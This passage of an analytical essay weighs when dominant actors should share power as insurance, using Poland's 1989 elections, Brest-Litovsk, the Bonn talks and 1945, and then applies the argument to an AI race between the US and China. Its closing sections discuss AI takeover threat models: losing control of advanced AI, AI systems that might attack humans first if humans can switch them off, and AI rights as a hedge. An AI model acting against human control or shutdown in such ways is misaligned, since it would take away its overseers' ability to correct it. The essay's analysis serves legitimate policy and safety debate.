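Gebethner says a senior party official found his plan academically interesting, but told him that the provincial secretaries were sure of winning under the majority system and that the party would trust their instincts.

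On 4 June, Solidarity won about 70 percent of the votes and the party about 25 percent. After the second round, Solidarity had every Sejm seat it could contest and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. The party had no senators. It had also put 35 prominent figures on an unopposed national list, and voters crossed out all but two.

Werblan's account allows a rough estimate of what the party risked in the Senate. He says the leaders counted on 50 to 60 percent of the votes and party headquarters expected 64 seats. He and Wiatr thought a proportional system would have given the party about 30 seats with its actual support.

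| Senate system | Party's seats if its estimate was right | Party's seats with its real support |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 64 | 0 |
| Proportional | 50 to 60 | about 30 |

The proportional system would therefore have given the party 4 to 14 fewer seats if its estimate was right and about 30 more if it was wrong. At the middle of that range, and with every seat counted equally, the majority system was the better choice only if the party was more than about 77 percent sure of its estimate. The party's leaders may well have felt that sure. But Werblan, Gebethner and Wiatr had all told them they were wrong, and Gebethner had warned for years against the method of crossing out names, which had already embarrassed official candidates in the Soviet Union.

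*How Communism Could Have Been Saved* (Kaminski 1999) finds that both sides would have accepted the single transferable vote, and that it would have been far better for the communists. Under this system, voters rank the candidates, and votes that don't help to elect a voter's first choice pass to the next one, so seats roughly match support. According to Hayden, Kaminski attributes the party's mistake to complicated rules, negotiators who knew little about them, and the impression that every system would give much the same result with the support the party expected. That apparent similarity was a good reason to pick the system that would hurt the party least if it had overestimated its support, but nobody in charge seems to have considered this.

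It is less clear that better rules would have kept the party in power. Solidarity would still have controlled the Senate with 70 seats. The party would still have needed two small allied parties for a majority in the Sejm, and in August those parties joined Solidarity, which made an opposition-led government possible. Hayden thinks the power-sharing arrangement might have survived a less humiliating defeat. Perhaps it would have, but the smaller parties had other reasons to leave, since the economy was failing and Moscow was no longer willing to rescue its allies.

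In Kaminski's analysis, Poland's ruling party consented to the elections because it overestimated its support. Overconfidence may lead a ruler to refuse to share anything, but it may also lead a ruler to offer rivals a contest it expects to win. If the party's leaders had known how unpopular they were, they might have negotiated better terms or offered no election at all.

Even this badly designed settlement left the communists with some power after their defeat. RRCHNM's *Solidarity Comes to Power* describes how opposition leaders worried that shutting the party out so drastically could provoke hardliners to act, perhaps with help from other Warsaw Pact countries. They agreed to change the electoral rules between the two rounds so that the coalition could fill the seats it had lost on the national list. In July, parliament elected Jaruzelski president by a single vote, and the first government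 led by Solidarity left communists in charge of the army and the police. Solidarity was now insuring itself too, because it had won the election without knowing whether it could survive a fight.

The party dissolved itself in January 1990. Its successor won the 1993 parliamentary election, and Aleksander Kwaśniewski, who had proposed the free Senate elections during the talks, became president of Poland in 1995. According to *Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation?* (2002), changes to the electoral law helped the former communists return, though Polish parties gained little from their efforts to shape the rules in their own favour.

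The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu made no deal to share power, and a firing squad shot him and his wife on 25 December 1989. But comparing him with the communists who negotiated at a Round Table overstates the benefit of sharing, because former communists could prosper without such a deal. Ion Iliescu, who had also been a senior Romanian communist, won the country's presidency five months after Ceaușescu's death without having negotiated his way out of power.

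### Germany at Brest-Litovsk

Early in 1918, Germany was negotiating with Russia's new Bolshevik government at Brest-Litovsk. On 10 February, the chief Russian negotiator, Leon Trotsky, announced that Russia would neither sign a peace nor go on fighting. German troops resumed their advance on 18 February, and on 3 March the Bolsheviks signed. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online reports that they accepted the German terms in full and lost eighteen provinces and almost 30 percent of Russia's pre-war population. Eight months later, Germany had to sign an armistice with the Western Allies that annulled the treaty.

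Germany had a real advantage over Russia, as its rapid advance in February proved, but it overestimated its chance of winning the whole war. France, Britain and the United States defeated Germany, and better terms for Russia would not have bound any of them to treat it gently. Germany is therefore a weaker example than it looks of an actor that took everything just before discovering its own weakness.

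The treaty did harm Germany. It kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the east while relying on an offensive in France to win the war. Other countries could also see from the treaty's terms what a German victory would mean. President Woodrow Wilson cited them on 6 April 1918 in a speech calling for force without limit. Germany's last imperial chancellor, Prince Maximilian of Baden, said that Trotsky had come away as a martyr for self-determination and the Germans "as violators of the smaller nations".

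A milder Treaty of Brest-Litovsk probably would not have changed the peace of 1919 very much. France wanted security and compensation because of what had happened on its own soil, and Wilson had gone to war a year before the treaty. The treaty is better evidence that an actor can be strong against one rival but weak against all of them together. A state judging its own power has to estimate its chance of imposing its terms on everyone who might later join in, which may be far lower than its chance of beating the rival it is negotiating with.

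### The Taliban and the Bonn talks

In late November 2001, seven weeks after the United States began its war against the Taliban, four Afghan groups met near Bonn to agree on a new government. The Taliban, who had just lost Kabul, were not among them. The agreement, signed on 5 December, made Hamid Karzai head of an interim administration. The Northern Alliance, the Taliban's main enemy in the civil war, held the ministries of defence, the interior and foreign affairs. The Taliban retook Kabul on 15 August 2021.

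Some evidence suggests that the new government could have included the Taliban. In the same week as the agreement, Taliban leaders in Kandahar, their last stronghold, offered to surrender the city to Karzai in return for an amnesty. The US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, publicly rejected any deal that would let the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, live there in dignity. When the former Taliban foreign minister surrendered in early 2002, the Americans imprisoned him. Lakhdar Brahimi, the United Nations envoy who chaired the talks, later called the Taliban's absence a mistake.

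Other evidence suggests a deal was out of reach. The Taliban had sheltered al-Qaeda and refused to hand over Osama bin Laden, so any American president would have found it very hard to accept them in government less than three months after the attacks of 11 September. Al-Qaeda assassins had killed the Northern Alliance's commander, Ahmad Shah Massoud, two days before those attacks, and the Alliance might have walked out. Accounts of the Kandahar offer also differ, and Omar may only have been stalling, since he escaped as the city fell.

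These objections apply much more strongly to seats at Bonn than to an amnesty. As insurance, letting ordinary commanders go home safely would have required very little of the new government, and it might have kept some of them out of the later insurgency. The United States could overthrow the Taliban, but it wrongly assumed that it could therefore keep them out of power. It later made much the same mistake with Saddam Hussein's supporters in Iraq.

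Nobody can say whether sharing power with the Taliban in 2001 would have protected the winners. The Taliban had sanctuaries in Pakistan, and corruption in Kabul turned many Afghans against the government, so war might have returned anyway. With a share of power, the Taliban might also have taken the rest sooner. When they won, they announced a general amnesty but gave the men they had defeated no significant share in government, and by 2023 the United Nations had recorded more than 200 killings of former officials and soldiers.

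### The surrenders of 1945

The Allies offered the Axis powers no settlement. In January 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Japan in September, although the Allies let Japan keep its emperor. Occupying armies then dissolved the old regimes, put leaders on trial and supervised new constitutions, and neither country has fought its former enemies since.

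During the Second World War, many people thought the First World War had ended too gently. German soldiers were still on foreign soil at the armistice of 1918, so nationalists could claim that traitors at home had betrayed an undefeated army. If wars begin when rivals disagree about their strength, as Blainey thought, total defeat helps by ending the disagreement. A compromise with the German or Japanese government might have let it rearm and fight again.

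Critics argued that the policy gave the enemy no reason to stop fighting, and historians still disagree about how many people died as a result. If it prolonged the war, exclusion harmed the Allies even though they really did have the advantage.

The insurance argument gave the Allies no reason to act differently in 1945. By then they could be almost certain of their strength, so even a small concession would have given up more than it was worth as insurance. They became generous only after they had won. Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952 and West Germany in 1955, and both became American allies. By that time the Soviet Union had become a rival and the United States wanted their help, so its generosity was partly insurance against the Soviets.

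### How long do settlements last?

Statistical research by the political scientist Monica Duffy Toft found that civil wars ending in a negotiated settlement have restarted more often than those ending in victory, and that victories by rebels have been especially durable. This at first seems to favour exclusion. But among 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie found that peace was more likely to last when the two sides shared power in more ways, including political offices, territory, the army and the economy.

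Both findings can be true, because Toft compared settlements with victories, while Hartzell and Hoddie compared settlements with one another. For a government that has decided to negotiate, Hartzell and Hoddie's finding implies that a thorough agreement may be safer than a thin one.

Toft's finding is much less useful to a government that is still deciding, because it can choose to keep fighting but can't choose to win. If the rebels win and rule peacefully for the next thirty years, the statistics record a durable peace, even though the government suffered the disaster that the insurance argument warns about. Some of the worst failures of exclusion therefore count as successes in the data, and the especially good record of rebel victories makes the problem worse.

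The wars also differ. Negotiated settlements often follow a stalemate that leaves both armies able to fight again, while a victory often destroys the loser's army. Settlements might therefore break down more often even if negotiating did nothing to cause it. Comparing settlements with one another could instead make power-sharing look more effective than it is, since rivals who already trust each other are probably more willing to share an army, and their peace might have lasted anyway. Foreign peacekeepers complicate both comparisons. Barbara Walter found that civil-war negotiations were much more likely to succeed when an outside power promised to protect the parties while they disarmed, so some of the success attributed to power-sharing may be due to that protection.

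### Why simple comparisons mislead

Historians and politicians remember Brest-Litovsk and Bonn because the side that imposed its terms later lost. They remember Athens's conduct before its surrender to Sparta for the same reason. Harsh victors who stayed strong are less memorable as warnings. In 1848, for example, the United States took about half of Mexico's territory after a war, and Mexico has never been in a position to take revenge. A fair test would have to count all the actors that took everything, including those that suffered no later loss.

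Even counting every case would not give a fair comparison, because rulers who share power are usually in more danger to begin with. Suppose that 100 confident rulers exclude their rivals, and ten of them later lose power and are imprisoned or killed. Another 100 rulers doubt their strength and share power. Fifty of them lose it, but their settlements protect half of those fifty, so 25 are imprisoned or killed. Sharing looks more dangerous in this comparison, although it halved the risk of prison or death for the rulers who lost power.

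A better comparison includes only rulers who lost power. Some research on political insurance has made this comparison, and found that former leaders were much less likely to end up in prison, in exile or dead if their country's courts were more independent. The result held in new and old democracies and in rich and poor ones. It comes closer than the other evidence to showing that this kind of insurance protects rulers who lose power.

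Even so, many of those leaders had inherited their courts from earlier governments and had not given up any power to create them. Politicians in countries with independent courts may also be less inclined to jail one another, or leaders there may commit fewer crimes. And a court protects a leader who has lost an election much better than one who has lost a war, so the finding is of little use in judging what Germany could have gained at Brest-Litovsk.

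## Does the argument hold for a lead in advanced AI?

Several writers have applied the insurance argument to a country that believes it is about to build far more powerful AI than anyone else. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, the temptation to take everything is greater than it has ever been, and so is the danger of losing.

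Such a lead would also be easy to misjudge. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that nobody has experience of the weapons AI might produce. He is writing about a conflict between humans and AI systems, but two governments comparing their AI programmes would face the same problem. However, a lead in AI differs from Athens's lead at sea in several ways, some of which make sharing less attractive.

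### A lead that grows by itself

Technological leads have usually faded. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article introducing a report from the research organisation RAND, cites Britain's early monopoly on industrial machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, which both ended as other countries copied the technology. An AI lead might grow instead, because each generation of AI can help to design the next. Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this could give the leader a "runaway advantage".

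Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models how this could happen without a war. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more AI and robots, which produce more output. Larger economies then grow faster than smaller ones. Suppose two countries that don't trade begin with 60 and 40 percent of world output. Forethought's growth formula gives the larger one infinite output at a certain date, which is impossible, so the formula can only describe the period before growth reaches physical limits. The larger country's share of world output is 67 percent halfway to that date, 86 percent nine-tenths of the way there, and 98 percent when 99 percent of the time has passed.

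A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else like this, because the others could trade among themselves. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and according to Forethought, a similar rise could take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

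Forethought takes very seriously the objection to this model that other countries can copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, so a German manufacturer might use American AI to build advanced robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading.

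If a lead does compound, an actor that overestimates its power can later gain the power it thought it had. This makes sharing less attractive to a leader that doesn't expect to be challenged in the meantime. Suppose an actor is 60 percent sure that it could already impose its terms. It also thinks that if it can't, there is a 70 percent chance that its lead will become large enough before anyone challenges it. Exclusion then has an 88 percent chance of working. With a premium of 0.1 and a payout of 0.5, exclusion is the better choice when that chance is above 83 percent, so compounding changes the actor's best choice from sharing to exclusion.

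How large a lead must be to be decisive depends on how quickly the leader can use it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model competing AI systems, and find that the leading system can disable a rival if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. The same condition should roughly apply to countries. If a rival is six months behind and needs two months to prepare, the leader has eight months to complete its attack. A six-month lead would therefore be decisive if an attack took a few weeks, but too short if the attack required three years to build a new kind of army.

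### Rivals who won't wait

Rivals can also see that a lead may compound, and that their best chance to stop it is early. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would act early. A state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) might succeed and dominate its rivals, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Both possibilities give rivals a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished.

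Hendrycks and colleagues think an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would be dangerous, because China would notice it and respond. They expect the major powers to deter one another from attempting such programmes, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

The risk of sabotage makes the case for inclusion much stronger. Suppose a leader is 90 percent sure of winning if nobody interferes. With the same premium and payout as before, it can expect 0.90 from exclusion and 0.86 from inclusion, so it should exclude its rivals. But if exclusion gives those rivals a one-in-three chance of crippling the project, the expected value of exclusion falls to 0.60. Most of the gain from sharing then comes from avoiding a fight, as Hobbes recommended, and even a leader certain of its superiority would have reason to share.

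A promise to share won't prevent sabotage unless rivals believe it, and because of the commitment problem, they have less reason to believe it as the leader pulls further ahead. To make the promise credible, the leader would probably have to let its rivals keep some means of stopping it.

Rivals may not have those means for long. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that deterrence by sabotage is stable only while countries can see and reach one another's AI projects. They can probably do both today, because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. While deterrence lasts, it also reduces the need for a settlement, because a country that can disable the leader's project has less to fear from falling behind.

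### A win that nobody can reverse

If one side wins permanently, it will have no later need for its reputation, so any agreement is less valuable as insurance. The parties therefore have to build in whatever protection they want before anyone wins.

A winning coalition may later exclude some of its own members. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. Any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who joins the first bloc might be excluded later, which is a reason to oppose the whole process.

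Forethought doubts that this would stop a bloc of countries with a common ideology, whose members may trust one another not to repeat the process. The risk is even smaller for a single country, because its government can prevent half of its economy from breaking away. The precedent is therefore a better argument for restraint within an alliance than by one dominant state.

A lead in advanced AI may also bring enormous resources. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have far more energy than all the others. Such growth in resources makes a share more attractive to an actor whose values have diminishing returns, as Drexler argues, but it makes no difference to one with linear values.

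### Overestimating control of the AI itself

A country that leads its rivals in AI may still overestimate its ability to control what it is building. Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that researchers are closer to building AI that matches humans at essentially every cognitive task than to knowing how to control it. He calls the competition to build such AI a suicide race because he thinks everyone will lose if anyone succeeds.

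A settlement with human rivals does not protect a leader that overestimates its control of its AI. Suppose a leader thinks it has an 80 percent chance of success, a 10 percent chance of losing to a rival and a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Exclusion is worth 0.80. Inclusion, with a premium of 0.1, is worth 0.77, of which 0.72 comes from the leader succeeding (0.8 × 0.9) and 0.05 from protection against the rival. Exclusion is therefore the better choice. If the whole 20 percent risk had come from rivals, inclusion would have been worth 0.82 and been the better choice.

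A settlement could still help if it let everyone develop AI more slowly and carefully. In the same example, if slower development halved the chance of losing control, inclusion would be worth about 0.815 and would again be the better choice. A deal that divided the proceeds without ending the race would not provide this benefit.

It is less clear whether several AI projects are safer than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each advanced AI system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If a single system wins, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will side with humanity, and humans may be able to ally with others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is probably safer, but accept that humans could be casualties of wars between the systems. More projects also give people more chances to misuse AI.

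### Share early, or secure the lead first?

Forethought wants the United States and China to agree on a division of future resources while neither knows who will win. It thinks this would also benefit everyone else, because two or more powers would leave room for different values, while a single ruler could impose one set of values forever. It considers this deal the most promising of the early agreements it discusses, and the hardest to achieve.

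Amodei wants democracies to secure the lead first. His coalition of democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would defend one another, spread the economic benefits of AI among themselves and reject its use for repression. The coalition would gradually admit other countries that met its standards, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

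He proposed much the same plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which Tegmark quotes. In that version, the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

This plan includes countries that accept the coalition's terms, but it doesn't insure the coalition against having overestimated its own power. If China overtook the coalition, it would have no obligation to countries that had spent years trying to hold it back.

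Amodei would probably reply that no such insurance is available. He fears that AI could let an autocracy watch and control its people so thoroughly that they could never overthrow it, and he thinks China has the clearest path to this. If the Chinese government would break any agreement once it had won, sharing power with it now would give democracies almost no protection. If it would use its share for permanent repression, the harm from sharing power would also be much greater than the loss of the share itself. Anyone who accepts both assumptions has little reason to share power with China, even if they doubt that democracies will win.

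In *2028* (2026), Anthropic calls for tighter export controls to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they will go best if the United States has a large advantage. It argues that a close race would push companies and governments on both sides to neglect safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy because it competes with the Chinese companies these controls would hold back.

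Forethought and Anthropic disagree about when to negotiate. Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States influence. Forethought's model implies that such a lead shrinks the two sides' total gains, although the stronger side may get a larger share. The model doesn't include the safety problems of a close race, but a binding deal reached while the two countries were nearly equal could itself reduce those problems.

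Tegmark's main objection to Amodei's plan is that a Western race for dominance virtually guarantees a Chinese one. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes another critic, who accuses Amodei of ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another. Both critics think the plan could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

Another proposal is for the rivals to build the technology together. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib for major powers to develop the most advanced AI jointly. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. Neither side could gain a secret lead through the joint project, though each could learn enough from it to start a secret project of its own.

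Some people would oppose any permanent division of the future, because today's leaders understand so little of what they would be dividing. For deals between individuals, Forethought suggests addressing this worry by capping the share of future resources that anyone can sign away, perhaps at 10 percent, and by letting a trusted future AI cancel agreements that were clearly foolish when made. Two governments could adopt similar limits, but they would have to agree on which AI to trust.

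Tegmark thinks neither country should build AI it can't control. He wants each to adopt strict safety standards in its own interest and develop only controllable "tool AI" for medicine, energy and other specific purposes. In his view, both would gain far more from this than either could by taking over the other's share of the world.

### Four ways to enforce a deal

No court can make the United States or China keep an agreement. Forethought suggests four devices that might, and admits weaknesses in all of them.

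Under **balanced growth**, the two powers could grow in proportion, so that neither gained a decisive advantage and each could retaliate against small violations by the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 worked partly on this principle, limiting defences against nuclear missiles so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable and neither was tempted to strike first. Balanced growth works only if each side can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Forethought concedes that a country might be able to build the crucial technologies in secret.

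Under staged renegotiation, a first agreement would cover only the resources that will be useful in the next 20 years or so, and talks about the rest would follow. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove. But if one power is much stronger when the talks resume, it can dictate the new terms. Both powers may therefore race for a better bargaining position as the talks approach, and the original deal could collapse.

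**Self-commitment by AI systems.** Each country could give AI systems the authority to retaliate against violations of the deal, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, designed to launch nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the leadership, was a crude version of this. A country could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal. However, inspectors from the other side might not be able to verify what the systems would do, and a false alarm could punish a country that had kept its word.

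The two countries could create an impartial military force controlled by AI systems that were bound to uphold the agreement. Any human force strong enough to enforce it would be worth capturing. Forethought hopes that the two sides could together design AI systems whose motives were tamper-proof and easy to check. If Tegmark is right that nobody knows how to control such systems, this is a long way off. The countries could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency, so that each would depend on the other.

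Forethought thinks these devices could work in combination. It is unsure whether a deal of this size is possible, but is more hopeful than not. It acknowledges that political leaders may find the most promising devices too strange and untested to rely on.

Leaders need much stronger guarantees when they are well ahead. Suppose an agreement to split everything equally either holds or fails completely, and if it fails, the other side takes everything. With Forethought's logarithmic values, a power with an even chance of winning the race should sign if the deal has more than a 54 percent chance of holding. A power with a 90 percent chance of winning should sign only if the deal has more than a 97 percent chance of holding. None of the four devices offers anything close to that certainty, so a confident leader could reasonably refuse an equal split. It might still concede a much smaller share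 on weaker guarantees.

### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

By early December 2026, neither country had agreed to share AI or the wealth and power it might bring. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) presents American dominance in AI as the Trump administration's goal. It asks whether AI will separate leading economies from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did.

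The American lead in models was probably fairly small. Anthropic estimated in May that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but stressed that such estimates were uncertain. The gap in computing power was much wider. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese companies partly make up for this by smuggling chips and renting data centres abroad.

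A lead of several months in AI may or may not give the United States the power to dictate terms to China. That depends on how fast AI progress compounds, how quickly the leader could turn better models into military or economic power, and whether China could copy or sabotage those models first. American officials who treat the lead as proof of that power are assuming favourable answers to all three questions.

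When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and China set up what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

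The two presidents also differed in how seriously they took the dangers. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. They planned to meet twice more in 2026, at international summits in China and the United States.

None of this amounts to an inclusive settlement. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it would not guarantee the loser of the race anything. The United States was still restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which is a policy of exclusion. The governments have announced no inspections so far, but the talks could eventually help with enforcement, because governments that regularly explain AI incidents to each other may learn how to inspect each other's projects.

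### Rights for AI systems as a hedge

Humans may also overestimate their power over AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI with its own goals has little to lose by attacking first if humans can switch it off or take whatever it produces. If it can earn and keep property by trading with humans, war would deprive it of future gains.

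In the insurance argument, the premium is whatever AI systems would own that humans could otherwise have kept, and the payout is a better chance of peace if humans lose control. Goldstein also considers including AI systems politically, either as citizens of existing countries or in a separate democratic state.

The proposal has the same weakness as a settlement between countries. An AI system that becomes much more powerful may no longer gain anything from trading with humans, and it could use the property it has accumulated against them. Goldstein recognises that rapid growth in AI capabilities would make bargains hard to keep, and suggests capping that growth. He also limits his analysis to systems roughly as powerful as humans, because bargaining models don't apply when one side is vastly more powerful than the other.

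Rights would therefore be most useful if humans have moderately overestimated their power, so that they can no longer command AI systems but can still harm them or offer them something they want. If humans really are in control, granting rights could still have serious drawbacks. AI systems that can be copied in large numbers might come to own a large part of the economy, and a government would find it difficult to take back rights it had granted only as a precaution.
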